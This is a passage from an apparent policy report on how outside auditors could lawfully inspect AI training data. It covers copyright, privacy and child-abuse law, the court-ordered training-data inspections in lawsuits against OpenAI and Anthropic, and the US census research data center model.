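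More decisions are pending. In October 2026 the judge in the music publishers' case against Anthropic seemed open to the company's fair use defence, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing she called the company's arguments "slippery", Law360 reported. In the combined cases against OpenAI, the last briefs on fair use were due on November 6 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit*, 2026).

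*Bartz* treats the source of a copy as a separate issue from its use, so an auditor who takes away a copy of a pirated library could face the same objection, however worthy the audit. By allowing an audit, the developer also risks exposing its own illegal copying. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack et al.) reports that developers commonly cite the threat of lawsuits as a reason for disclosing less about their datasets.

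The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Running documents through a model and an autoencoder should qualify. Article 3 covers universities and other non-profit or public-interest research bodies. They may keep their copies to verify results, and a contract can't take the right away. Article 4 covers everyone else, including a commercial audit firm, but rightsholders can opt their works out.

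Both exceptions require lawful access to the work. An auditor has lawful access to a freely available web page, but probably not to a pirated book or to a textbook that the publisher licensed only to the developer. The exceptions cover automated analysis, but not a person reading the top passages. An auditor in the EU could therefore compute the feature's activity under Article 3 or 4, but might then need another justification for saving the passages that explain it.

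German courts have started to define the limits of copyright exceptions. In September 2024 a Hamburg court accepted that LAION, a non-profit that publishes datasets of links to images, could rely on the research exception when it downloaded a photograph to check its caption. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained memorised copies of song lyrics, and that the exceptions for text and data mining did not cover those copies. Under the Munich ruling, an auditor who receives a copy of a model's weights may also be receiving copies of protected works.

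The UK exception is narrower. Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 allows a person with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research, which would exclude many paid audits. Passing the copy to someone else without the rightsholder's permission infringes copyright, so a university team could analyse text it already had access to but could not give its copies to a second team to check the result. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the High Court held that an image model's weights were not an "infringing copy" because they did not store the photographs, and Getty obtained permission to appeal. The court did not decide whether training itself infringes, because Getty had dropped its main claim about training, which took place outside the UK.

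### Personal data and health records

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any "processing" of personal data, which it defines to include consulting a record as well as storing or sharing it. An auditor who reads a patient's letter on the developer's screen is therefore processing personal data, even if they copy nothing. The UK has kept a similar version of the regulation.

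It makes no general exception for information that is already public. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with California's privacy law, which excludes much information that people have lawfully made public. That exclusion should not cover a leaked hospital letter, since neither the patient nor the hospital chose to publish it. But California's law applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, so it may not cover a non-profit auditor. Oregon's law covers non-profits and requires opt-in consent for health data, but it applies only to organisations that handle data on many people.

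Under the GDPR, the people described in the text could consent, but nobody can ask them until someone has read the text and found out who they are, so the auditor needs another lawful basis. A public body could rely on a task that the law gives it, and a developer legally required to submit to an audit could rely on that obligation. A private auditor would probably rely on "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, explained in Opinion 28/2024 how this basis applies to AI models. The interest must be lawful and clearly stated, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Checking a model for leaked medical records has a good chance of meeting these conditions.

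Using health data requires a further justification under Article 9 of the GDPR, and legitimate interests do not provide one. The condition for data that a person has "manifestly made public" does not cover leaked data. Another condition allows scientific research, but it depends on EU or national legislation that sets safeguards, so its scope differs between countries. A university study with ethics approval has a much better case than a consultancy hired for two weeks. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 counts privately funded and commercial work as scientific research if it can reasonably be described as scientific, but not every compliance check would meet that test.

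The developer could instead hire the auditor as its "processor", meaning someone who handles data on its behalf. This avoids some of the difficulty, but a processor has to follow the developer's instructions, which is awkward for an auditor who is supposed to be independent. The arrangement also works only if the developer can lawfully hold the records itself.

Data minimisation limits what the auditor may see, even when there is a good justification. The auditor should not receive all 4,000 documents if 117 are enough, or a whole letter if a paragraph is enough. Removing names helps, possibly a lot. In *EDPS v. SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that data with identities replaced by codes is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to reverse the codes. But free text is hard to clean that thoroughly, because a rare disease and a village can together identify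 someone who isn't named. In the UK, it is an offence to deliberately re-identify people in de-identified data without permission from the organisation responsible for it, but there is a defence for those who test how well the protection works and report what they find.

Under Opinion 28/2024, the Board would treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, deliberately or through ordinary queries, is insignificant. An auditor who holds the weights of the "clinical notes" model may therefore hold personal data before requesting any documents.

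The privacy rule under HIPAA, the main US federal law on medical records, binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but generally not an AI developer that picked up a leaked letter in a web crawl. If a hospital gives notes to the developer directly, the rule does apply, but it allows several ways to share them. The hospital can get the patients' authorisation, or ask a review board to waive that requirement for research. It can strip out 18 kinds of identifier, or have an expert certify that the risk of re-identification is very small. It can also release a "limited data set", with names removed but dates left in, under an agreement that restricts who may use it. The developer's right to read that data doesn't extend to an auditor who isn't named in the agreement.

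In England and Wales, health records are also subject to a duty of confidence. The authorities can lift it for medical purposes without asking each patient, but auditing a chatbot may not count as a medical purpose. A new EU regulation on health data will let people apply for permits to use records in secure settings, for purposes that include evaluating algorithms. Most of those provisions apply only from 2029. A permit would give an auditor access to hospital records, which might help in testing a feature, but it would not give access to the developer's leaked copies.

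### What an audit of an open dataset found

Hong and colleagues examined DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from web pages crawled between 2014 and 2022. Its curators had blurred the faces they detected and warned that sensitive data was likely to remain. People had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions more than two million times.

The researchers downloaded a random 0.1 per cent of the dataset, or 12.8 million samples. Software flagged text that looked like names, card numbers and medical details, but it produced so many false alarms that they checked the flagged items by hand. They found credit cards with security codes, passports, driving licences, social security numbers and birth certificates. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption.

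The researchers' most careful count was of résumés. A keyword search returned 3,770 samples, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Removing blank templates, illegible pages and obvious fakes left 805. The researchers then looked for each person online and found 168 matches, accepting one only if at least three details agreed, such as job title, city and graduation year. From this they estimated, with 95 per cent confidence, that the full collection contains 136,000 to 200,000 such résumés. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some résumés and not everyone has a public profile. They also estimated that the blurring had missed at least 100 million faces.

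These figures are for images and captions, so they can't be applied to a corpus of text. But CommonPool came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers of language models also use, and CommonPool's curators had tried to protect people's privacy. Leaked medical records could also appear in training data. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same kind. One of its creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because the dataset contained only links.

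The study was possible because anyone can download CommonPool. The researchers still had to handle what they found carefully. They kept the images on a secure server, reported totals, and rewrote the examples in their paper so that nobody could search for the originals.

### Images that nobody may open

Sexual images of children are different because no rightsholder, patient or developer can consent to an outsider seeing them. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess such an image or to access one with intent to view it, with no exception for research or audits. A narrow defence protects someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them. Even in criminal trials, the images stay in government or court custody, and the defendant's experts must examine them there.

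English courts treat opening a child sexual abuse image on a computer as "making" one. A legitimate reason is a defence to possessing such an image but not to making one, although a separate defence covers work on criminal investigations. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to criminalise possession and knowing access but lets them allow scientific uses, so an auditor's position depends on the country.

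In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory checked LAION-5B for child sexual abuse images without looking at them. The dataset was a table of about 5 billion links and captions, with a score for how likely each image was to be unsafe. Thiel submitted links with high scores to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that turns each image into a short code called a hash. It then compares the hash with those of images that investigators have already confirmed as abuse. Resizing or lightly editing an image changes its hash only slightly, so PhotoDNA can also recognise altered copies. Thiel also searched for images that resembled the matches, and specialists at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who are allowed to view such material, checked many of the results.

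The study found more than 3,200 suspected images, and outside bodies confirmed about 1,000 of them. The true number was probably larger, because many links were dead and hash matching detects only images already on a list. LAION withdrew the dataset that December and published a cleaned version in August 2024, as Hong and colleagues recount.

Hashes could also help with the clinical notes. To have the developer search for records known to have leaked, a hospital could supply hashes of their sentences instead of the text.

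The UK has moved towards letting authorised testers work with child sexual abuse material. Companies that test whether a model can produce such images are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk", the Home Office minister Lord Hanson told a fellow peer in a letter. To address this, Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences. These include possessing indecent photographs of children and possessing written guides to abusing them, which is relevant to auditing a text corpus. The testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

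Section 111 came into force on June 29, 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers have made the regulations and authorised a tester, and there is no sign yet that they have. It covers testing whether technology was made to create prohibited material or could be used to create it. An auditor might argue that opening training data is "in connection with" such a test, but the section seems to have been written for tests of a model's output, so it may not protect an auditor who only wants to know what a corpus contains.

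The Act also makes it an offence to possess a model made or adapted for creating such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. People who assist Ofcom, the online safety regulator, in its work have a defence. The offence was not in force when the Act passed. Once it is in force, an auditor of a suspect image model could need legal protection to hold the model's weights as well as the training data.

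### Contracts and trade secrets

When a publisher licenses textbooks to a developer, the licence may restrict who can see the files and for what purpose. Showing them to an auditor could breach the contract even if copyright law would allow it. Only the publisher can waive the restriction. A developer with dozens of such licences would have to ask dozens of publishers, some of which may be suing it over other material. Before paying for future data, the developer can simply ask for a clause that allows independent audits.

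EU law overrides contract terms that would defeat the research exception in Article 3, and section 29A does the same for UK researchers. These rules help people who already have lawful access to the text, but they don't oblige the developer to give anyone access.

Trade secrecy is the easiest restriction to lift, because the secret belongs to the developer. Information generally counts as a trade secret if its secrecy makes it valuable and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer can show its list of sources to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement without losing trade secret protection. A court can also order disclosure and use a protective order to limit who sees the material.

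The difficulty comes when the auditor wants to publish. If a confidentiality agreement lets the developer veto any statement about the data, the auditor could find leaked records and be unable to tell anyone. Both sides should agree beforehand on which findings the auditor may report, and to whom. If they don't, the law gives the auditor some protection. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime or other violation. The EU's trade secrets directive has an exception for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. Neither would allow an auditor to publish a developer's full list of sources just because it was interesting.

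### When the data has to be destroyed

The law sometimes requires a developer to delete data that an auditor would later want to inspect. After the ruling in *Bartz*, Anthropic agreed to pay the authors and publishers $1.5 billion and to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, subject to any legal duty to preserve them. The court had granted preliminary approval by October 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Status of all 51 copyright lawsuits v. AI* (2025). The settlement does not require Anthropic to destroy any models. Rightsholders have good reason to want the files destroyed, but an outsider can't then run them through a model to see which features they activate.

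Privacy law can have the same effect. Under the GDPR, people may ask an organisation to erase their data, and the organisation should not keep personal data for longer than it needs. Opinion 28/2024 says that regulators dealing with unlawful training could order a developer to erase part of a dataset or, if smaller measures aren't enough, the whole dataset or even the model. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures, as well as the data. If only the data is deleted, the "clinical notes" feature stays in the weights, but auditors no longer have the data that would explain it.

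The GDPR lets a developer keep some data despite an erasure request, for example if the data is needed for a legal claim or if erasing it would seriously impair scientific research. A US company that expects a lawsuit also has to preserve relevant evidence. But a voluntary audit that might take place next year is a weak justification for keeping 4,000 patient records.

It is better to inspect the files before deleting them. A settlement or a regulator's order could give an independent auditor a month with the files and then require their destruction. The auditor would keep a record of how many documents there were, where they came from, which models trained on them and how strongly the documents activated the feature. Hashes are of limited use, because a hash can confirm that a document was in the set only if somebody still has the document.

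Data also disappears without anyone ordering its deletion. CommonPool, like LAION-5B, is a table of links to images. Every image was available when CommonPool's curators built it in 2023, but two years later 21 per cent of the links in Hong and colleagues' sample failed. Some websites had closed and others had blocked the download tool. An auditor relying on a developer's list of web addresses would lose evidence in the same way.

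### Which law applies to the clinical notes?

The table sorts the three possible explanations of the 4,000 documents by the restrictions that matter most.

| The documents are | Main restriction | What it limits | Who can consent | Best route for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked patient records | Privacy and health confidentiality | Viewing, keeping and sharing | The patients | Research provisions, or an audit that the law requires |
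| Medical textbooks | Copyright, and a licence if the developer bought them | Copying, and showing to third parties | The publishers | Fair use in the US; text-mining exceptions in the EU and UK |
| Hospital drama scripts | Copyright, and sometimes a licence | Copying | The writers or studios | The same as for textbooks |

Patient records may be copyrighted too, since somebody wrote them, but privacy is by far the bigger obstacle. Textbooks can raise privacy issues if their sample notes describe real people.

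The auditor doesn't know which row applies until someone has looked, so the first look has to follow the rules for patient records. Removing the names would reduce the intrusion, but it could also remove the evidence. Without the patient, the doctor and the date, a real letter may read the same as a scriptwriter's imitation, and a hospital would need those details to confirm a leak.

An auditor could often learn more from a document's source than from its text. If 3,000 of the 4,000 documents came from a publisher's files and 900 from a website of television scripts, the auditor could provisionally sort those 3,900 without reading them. The list of sources is a trade secret, but the developer can agree to show it. The auditor would then have to open only the remaining 100, plus a small sample of the others to check the source records.

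## What happened when courts ordered access to training data?

Courts can force a developer to open its files, which auditors usually can't do. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. If one side refuses, a judge can order it to comply. Copyright owners have used discovery to get access to training data. The fullest public record of this comes from the lawsuits that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI in federal court in New York.

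### A room in San Francisco

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023. In February 2024 it asked OpenAI for documents showing how much of its journalism was in the training data, and for a list of every sample in the datasets. OpenAI instead offered to let the publishers inspect the pretraining data for ChatGPT's models, once both sides had agreed on rules.

At a hearing on September 12, 2024, OpenAI's lawyer said the company did "not currently have tools to search" the datasets efficiently, and that a search would take either side a very long time. OpenAI proposed that the publishers search the datasets themselves, on laptops it would provide in a single room in San Francisco. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the case, asked why that would be more efficient but ordered the arrangement, which became known as the "sandbox". This account comes from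 a motion that the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group that includes the Times and the New York Daily News, filed almost two years later. The motion quotes the hearing transcript but gives one side's version.

*Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2024), which Wang approved on October 4, set the agreed rules for inspecting OpenAI's training data. The publishers' lawyers and experts had to sign a confidentiality agreement, and their names had to reach OpenAI five business days before their first visit. They had to show photo identification, sign in and out, and leave phones, cameras and drives outside the room. Inside, they used a laptop connected to a host computer that held the data, with a file that listed the datasets and explained their layout. OpenAI could watch from outside the room, but only to check that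 nobody was recording, copying or transmitting the data.

Visitors could not copy training text into their notes, but they could write down statistics such as the number of hits, file sizes and match scores. To get a copy of any text, they saved it in a "Print Request" folder with its file path and line numbers. OpenAI then had seven business days to provide a copy or object that the request was excessive or unjustified. If the sides could not agree, the publishers could ask the judge to decide.

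Much of the order would suit an audit. An auditor could write down counts and feature scores immediately, and the few passages needed for a report would go through a review with a deadline. But the order also designated the data and all notes about it "attorneys' eyes only", so an auditor under that rule could not publish any findings.

### Disruptions and an erased drive

By November 1, the publishers' lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days in the room. In a joint letter with OpenAI, the publishers told Wang they had found millions of their works and did not know how many more there were. They complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and said OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches that were still running. They asked Wang to make OpenAI identify which of their works it had trained on.

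In its half of the letter, OpenAI said the publishers' consultants had apparently caused the disruptions by overloading the file system with malformed searches. It said the disruptions stopped once the consultants managed their computing resources better, and that other plaintiffs had inspected the data smoothly. OpenAI had put several hundred terabytes of text on a purpose-built system and installed hundreds of tools. Some of the software the publishers requested was for maps and audio, and some did not exist. OpenAI also said it had offered to run the better-defined searches itself, but the publishers had not sent the necessary details.

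On November 14, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of two virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The publishers had "no reason to believe" this was deliberate, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* reported that OpenAI recovered only some of the data, and that the publishers could not use it to trace how their articles had entered the models.

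OpenAI's lawyers denied deleting any evidence. They said the publishers had asked for a configuration change, which removed the folder structure and some file names from a drive meant for temporary storage, according to Sensi's *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit (updated)*. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI says the Times lost no actual data and only had to run its searches again.

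It's unclear from the public filings who was at fault. If OpenAI's account is right, a single configuration change disrupted the publishers' saved results. File names and folders matter in an audit too, because they may be the only sign that a "clinical notes" document came from a publisher's files rather than a web crawl.

### Could OpenAI have searched the data all along?

After the erasure, the publishers argued that OpenAI was in the best position to search its own data. They spent another three months negotiating which searches OpenAI would run. In June 2025 OpenAI produced some of the datasets the publishers wanted, which they describe as the results of searches for their articles.

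On July 9, 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct in discovery. Their motion alleges that when they sued, OpenAI already had tools to find their articles in its training data and had used them. The allegation mainly concerns Project Giraffe, OpenAI's internal work on regurgitation, which is when a model repeats its training text. According to the motion, OpenAI searched its training datasets for the publishers' content, then narrowed the results to articles that a model was likely to repeat.

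The publishers rely mainly on an April 2026 deposition (questioning under oath before trial) of Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who testified on the company's behalf. Wang had ordered this second session after finding that Monaco was poorly prepared for the first and that OpenAI's lawyers had obstructed the questioning. The publishers want to be reimbursed for their costs, including those of the inspection, and want limits on what OpenAI may argue about ChatGPT's output. They are not seeking sanctions against Microsoft, according to The New York Times (2026), which is itself a plaintiff.

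The published motion redacts the key testimony, so the public can't check the central allegation, which OpenAI rejects. In August 2026 the company accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on discovery, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It also argued that the motion mischaracterises events and treats routine discovery practices as violations, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). In February 2025, OpenAI had told the court that the Giraffe tool did not do what the publishers were asking for.

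The motion appears to be undecided. OpenAI's timeline of the case runs to October 30, 2026 and lists no ruling on it. In March 2026, Wang put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Both sides could be partly right. A tool that finds articles a model is likely to repeat may not be able to list every article in several hundred terabytes. The search tool OLMoTrace is fast only because it uses a 40-terabyte index, built in advance, of its 4.6 trillion tokens. If OpenAI had 300 terabytes of text, that would be about 75 trillion tokens at four bytes each, and a similar index would need roughly 650 terabytes. OpenAI could have built one, but it may not have had one in September 2024. In that case, its statement at the hearing could have been accurate but still misleading if it had already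 run narrower searches that would have helped.

An auditor who asks a developer "Can you search your data?" could get an equally unhelpful answer. It would be better to ask which searches the developer has already run, with which tools and on which files, and to get a written answer from an engineer who knows.

### Nineteen billion redactions

The publishers also wanted ChatGPT conversations, to see how often the model repeated their articles. They asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step, with personal details removed. OpenAI then offered to select the potentially relevant conversations itself by matching short runs of words, as it explained in a letter to Wang (OpenAI, 2025). Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million.

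OpenAI handed over the conversations in December 2025. The publishers say they contained more than 19 billion redactions, or nearly 1,000 per conversation. OpenAI had used an AI redaction tool and added further layers of redaction. At a hearing in January, Wang said this had left the data "unusable", according to the transcript quoted in the motion. OpenAI supplied a less redacted version a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say it still hid many of their names and web addresses, which made it harder to search for their articles.

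OpenAI had a serious reason to redact, since the people in those conversations had nothing to do with the lawsuit. But nobody seems to have checked beforehand whether the publishers could still answer their question with the redacted text. An auditor and a developer could run that check on a few hundred documents. One reviewer would sort the originals into patient records, textbooks and fiction, and another would sort the redacted copies. If the second reviewer did much worse, the developer would need to change the redaction tool before using it on the full dataset.

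Consistent substitutes can also preserve more information than blacking out text. If the tool replaces a hospital's name with "Hospital 12" wherever it occurs, an auditor can still see that 60 letters came from the same hospital, which would suggest a leak.

### Inspection rules in other cases

OpenAI accepted similar conditions in another case in September 2024, when it agreed to let representatives of Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and other authors view its training data in San Francisco. Futurism described this as the first time OpenAI had allowed an outside party to do so. The computer used for viewing had no connection to the internet or any other network, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). The court later ordered OpenAI to produce a complete dataset under an updated security plan, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat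 Up* (2025). Microsoft's rules, in the *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025), also provide for a secured laptop in a secure room.

The authors who sued Anthropic in *Bartz* negotiated nearly the same terms, which the two sides submitted to the court as the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025). The table shows where these terms differ from the New York rules.

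| | OpenAI and the news publishers | Anthropic and the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Training data | Training data and source code |
| Software provided | Tools "sufficient for viewing and searching" | Python and four named packages for data and text analysis |
| Notice for extra software | Seven days | Five days |
| Long searches | OpenAI tries to provide 24-hour access for several days | No promise of 24-hour access |
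| Statistics in notes | Expressly allowed | Not mentioned |
| Deadline to answer a print request | Seven business days | Five business days |
| Inspection elsewhere | At a secure location OpenAI chooses | The same, and the parties may agree to send out portions of the data |

These rules closely resemble the rules for inspecting source code in patent lawsuits. A company that accuses a competitor of copying its invention may need to read the competitor's software, which the competitor wants to keep secret. The usual compromise is to let the company read the code on a secured computer in a locked room, with no internet access and a limit on printed pages. The federal court in northern California publishes a model order for patent cases that contains almost the same sentence about watching visitors through the window. The New York rules also mention "Source Code Computers", a term apparently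 left over from an older template.

The format suits source code because an expert can read the important files in a few days. Nobody can read hundreds of terabytes of training data, so inspectors have to write programs and leave them running. The New York rules allow this by providing a network connection and 24-hour access, but the dispute in November 2024 shows how much can go wrong when two hostile teams share a large computer system.

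In patent cases, courts often bar people who have read a competitor's code from drafting patents in the same field for a year or two. A developer could similarly ask an auditor who has seen its list of data sources not to advise a rival on training data for a set period. This would protect the developer without restricting what the auditor may report.

### Applying the lessons to an audit

Problems with tools are the easiest to fix in advance. The developer could give the auditor a small public dataset in the same file format, on a copy of the same system, and let the auditor test its programs there first. A feature check would also need a copy of the model and the graphics processors to run it, and neither the New York rules nor the Anthropic terms provide for these.

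The two sides should also agree on a computing budget before work begins. In the New York case, the publishers and OpenAI argued over queries to OpenAI's models as well as access to its data. The publishers estimated in 2024 that they needed about $800,000 worth of queries at retail prices, while OpenAI wanted to cap what it provided at $15,000 worth. If the "clinical notes" model were large, running it over its whole corpus would cost far more than either sum.

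The developer should usually run the large searches and the auditor should check them. Once the developer has scored all 10 billion documents, the auditor can pick 300 at random and recompute their scores in the room. If 1 per cent of the scores were wrong, this check would find at least one error about 95 per cent of the time. It would almost certainly miss tampering limited to the 4,000 documents that matter.

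The auditor can also estimate what a search missed by running a second one with a different method. Suppose the developer's search finds 3,000 clinical documents, the auditor's finds 400, and 300 appear in both. The developer's search has then found three-quarters of the auditor's documents. If it found the same share of all the others, the total is about 4,000:

N ≈ (3,000 × 400) / 300 = 4,000

The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same documents, such as letters in Portuguese.

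The New York rules required a log of who entered the room, but not of what happened on the computers. A record of every search, crash and configuration change would have helped show whether malformed searches or a poor setup caused the disruptions. Litigants have reason to resist such a record because their searches reveal their legal strategy. Auditors have less reason to object, though they may not want the developer to see which documents they suspect. A third party could keep the log and show it to either side only if a dispute arose. The auditor's results should be backed up on a separate drive, and nobody should change the system without written notice of what the change might erase.

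In May 2026 OpenAI told the publishers that 78 million chat logs, which it had resisted producing for months, had been on the inspection machine since April 2025. The publishers had not recognised them, and suggest that OpenAI either buried the data or did not realise it was there. An inventory giving each file's origin, date and purpose could have saved time and prevented the confusion in both cases.

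Neither the New York rules nor the Anthropic terms provide for a technical referee. Disputes go to the lawyers and then to the judge, who has to choose between two accounts of why a file system failed. The publishers say their dispute with OpenAI had involved at least 14 motions and 11 hearings before they asked for sanctions. Federal courts can appoint a neutral expert to help with such questions. An auditor and a developer could name an engineer in their contract, give that person access to the log, and agree to accept the engineer's decisions about software, crashes and redactions, which would be due within a few days.

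An audit would be easier than a lawsuit in some ways. The publishers wanted to find every article, because each one might support a claim for damages. An auditor can often work from a sample, such as 117 of the 4,000 clinical documents. The developer also has less reason to fight an auditor who isn't asking for money, though a finding that it trained on leaked records could lead to lawsuits.

The auditor's question is harder than the publishers', because the publishers had the titles, web addresses and full text of the articles they were looking for, while an auditor investigating the "clinical notes" feature may not know which hospital, country or language to look for. Courts also limit discovery to evidence relevant to the claims in a case, so a publisher's lawsuit would not normally entitle anyone to look for patient records.

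The biggest difference is that a voluntary auditor has no judge to turn to. The publishers could ask Wang to order OpenAI to produce evidence, recall an unprepared witness or explain 19 billion redactions, but still waited more than two years for some of what they wanted. If a developer in a voluntary audit refuses to install a program or stops answering questions, the auditor can usually only withdraw and say why, or enforce the contract if it covers the problem. The contract should therefore guarantee that the auditor can publish a description of any access the developer refused.

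## How do census research data centers let outsiders use confidential records?

The US Census Bureau has let outsiders work on confidential records under standing rules since 1994, when it opened a research data center in Boston, according to the New York City Independent Budget Office's *Changes in Federal Data Access* (2025). The publishers and OpenAI, by contrast, had to write rules for one room and one lawsuit. The bureau's records include people's and businesses' answers to censuses and surveys, and data from other agencies, such as tax returns. There were 37 centers in September 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*. Most are on university campuses or in Federal Reserve banks.

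It's hard to find out how many people use the census research data centers. When the twentieth center opened in 2015, the network had about 700 researchers and more than 200 projects, according to the Census Bureau (2015). A later Census Bureau notice mentions more than 600 projects, but that count includes finished ones, so it doesn't show how many are active.

The Census Bureau wants outsiders to find faults in its data. Each record depends on many decisions about definitions, coding and editing, and the Bureau's *Partner and Collaborating Agencies* explains that their effects only become clear when skilled researchers use the records. The researchers get data that nobody could publish, and the Independent Budget Office gives two examples. Raj Chetty, John Friedman and colleagues linked census answers to 21 years of tax returns to study how children's later earnings and incarceration rates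 vary with race, gender and parental income. David Card, Jesse Rothstein and Moises Yi used employers' quarterly earnings reports to study how pay changes when workers move between industries.

### From proposal to published table

Suppose an economist wants to know how closing a large factory affects wages at nearby firms. Public tables don't show individual firms, so the economist applies for access to confidential records through a website that 16 federal statistical agencies share.

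The Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* lists seven criteria for approval. The economist must show, among other things, that public data would not be enough and that the purpose is statistical, meaning that the project describes groups rather than making decisions about a particular person or business. The Bureau prohibits commercial, regulatory and enforcement uses. The project must also benefit the Bureau, because Title 13, the federal law that governs the census, lets it bring in temporary staff only to help with its own work. The economist might offer to check how accurately the Bureau's records date factory closures.

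At least two subject experts review the proposal, and other staff check policy, disclosure risk and whether the data is available. The Bureau allows itself up to 12 weeks for this review. Most of its business data contains tax information, so the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also has to approve projects that use it, which can take longer. Revisions are common enough to plan for. The Bureau approved one application only on its fourth version, according to *Application History*, a log on the shared SAP Portal website.

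The economist then applies for Special Sworn Status, which involves fingerprints, a background investigation and an interview. Applicants must have lived in the US for three of the past five years and belong to a US institution. Those who pass swear an oath of confidentiality that binds them for life. If they disclose protected information, they face the same penalties as Census Bureau employees. The Bureau's *Researcher Handbook* (2026) lists these as a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

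The economist can enter the room only after that. Cameras monitor it, and researchers may not let anyone else in, even a cleaner or a colleague who forgot a badge. The desk has a thin client, a terminal with no hard drive. It displays data from the Bureau's servers in Bowie, Maryland, and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. The terminal has no internet connection, and Bureau staff log everything users do, according to the Census Bureau's *Secure Research Environment*.

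The economist can open only the datasets approved for the project. Browsing confidential records out of curiosity is illegal. A new dataset or line of research needs further permission. The Bureau rarely expands a project's scope, and never more than twice.

Researchers can't take anything out of the room until it passes a disclosure review. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024) applies this rule to notes, programs and descriptions in words as well as tables. The center's administrator reviews the request first. A disclosure avoidance officer then approves it or refers it to the Disclosure Review Board, a standing committee that handles riskier cases. The Bureau tells researchers to allow six weeks for the review.

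Reviewers want to know how many people or firms lie behind each number, and whether one firm dominates it. One of their tests is the p-percent rule. Suppose three firms in a town have sales of $100 million, $40 million and $5 million, and the economist wants to publish the total of $145 million. The second-largest firm can subtract its own $40 million and conclude that the largest sells at most $105 million, which is within 5 per cent of the truth. If T is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the reviewers refuse to release T when

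T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

If p is 10, the left side is 5 and the right side is 10, so the Bureau can't publish the total. The Bureau keeps some of the values it uses in these rules secret. Reviewers also check what readers could work out by subtracting one published result from another. They track a project's combined output, so researchers can't avoid these checks by splitting a large request into small ones.

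Researchers who need only the direction of a result can use a faster route. The economist could ask to release the finding that wages fell by a statistically significant amount, without giving the amount.

The published paper includes a disclaimer that the views are the author's and that the Bureau has checked the work for confidentiality. The economist must also give the Bureau a working paper, a technical report and a final account of how the project benefited the Bureau.

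### Delays, costs and recent changes

Applicants can't submit the background paperwork until the Bureau has approved the project, and the Bureau advises them to allow at least three to four months after that. With the 12-week review and the six-week output check, they wait seven or eight months in total, in addition to the time the research takes. That may be tolerable for academics, whose projects last for years. For example, an application that the SAP Portal (2026) received in April asked for 60 months.

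The Bureau doesn't charge researchers directly for its data, but the centers may charge for access, in amounts that vary by location. Other agencies have their own fees. The National Center for Health Statistics charges at least $3,000 per project and may add $1,800 for a sworn status application, according to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees*. BEA, the agency that calculates US economic output, expects to charge $7,744 for the first year of a project approved in fiscal 2027. In fiscal 2024, the charge for linking outside records about people to the Bureau's records was at least $25,000 per dataset.

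Access is unequal in other ways. The Census Bureau considers only proposals from social scientists on subjects that its surveys and censuses cover. Researchers who live abroad can't take part. Some experienced researchers may work from home if they accept a video inspection of their office at least once a year. But the Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research* lists six agencies that don't allow this, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The economist's tax-linked data would not qualify for remote access either under the rules as of June 2026.

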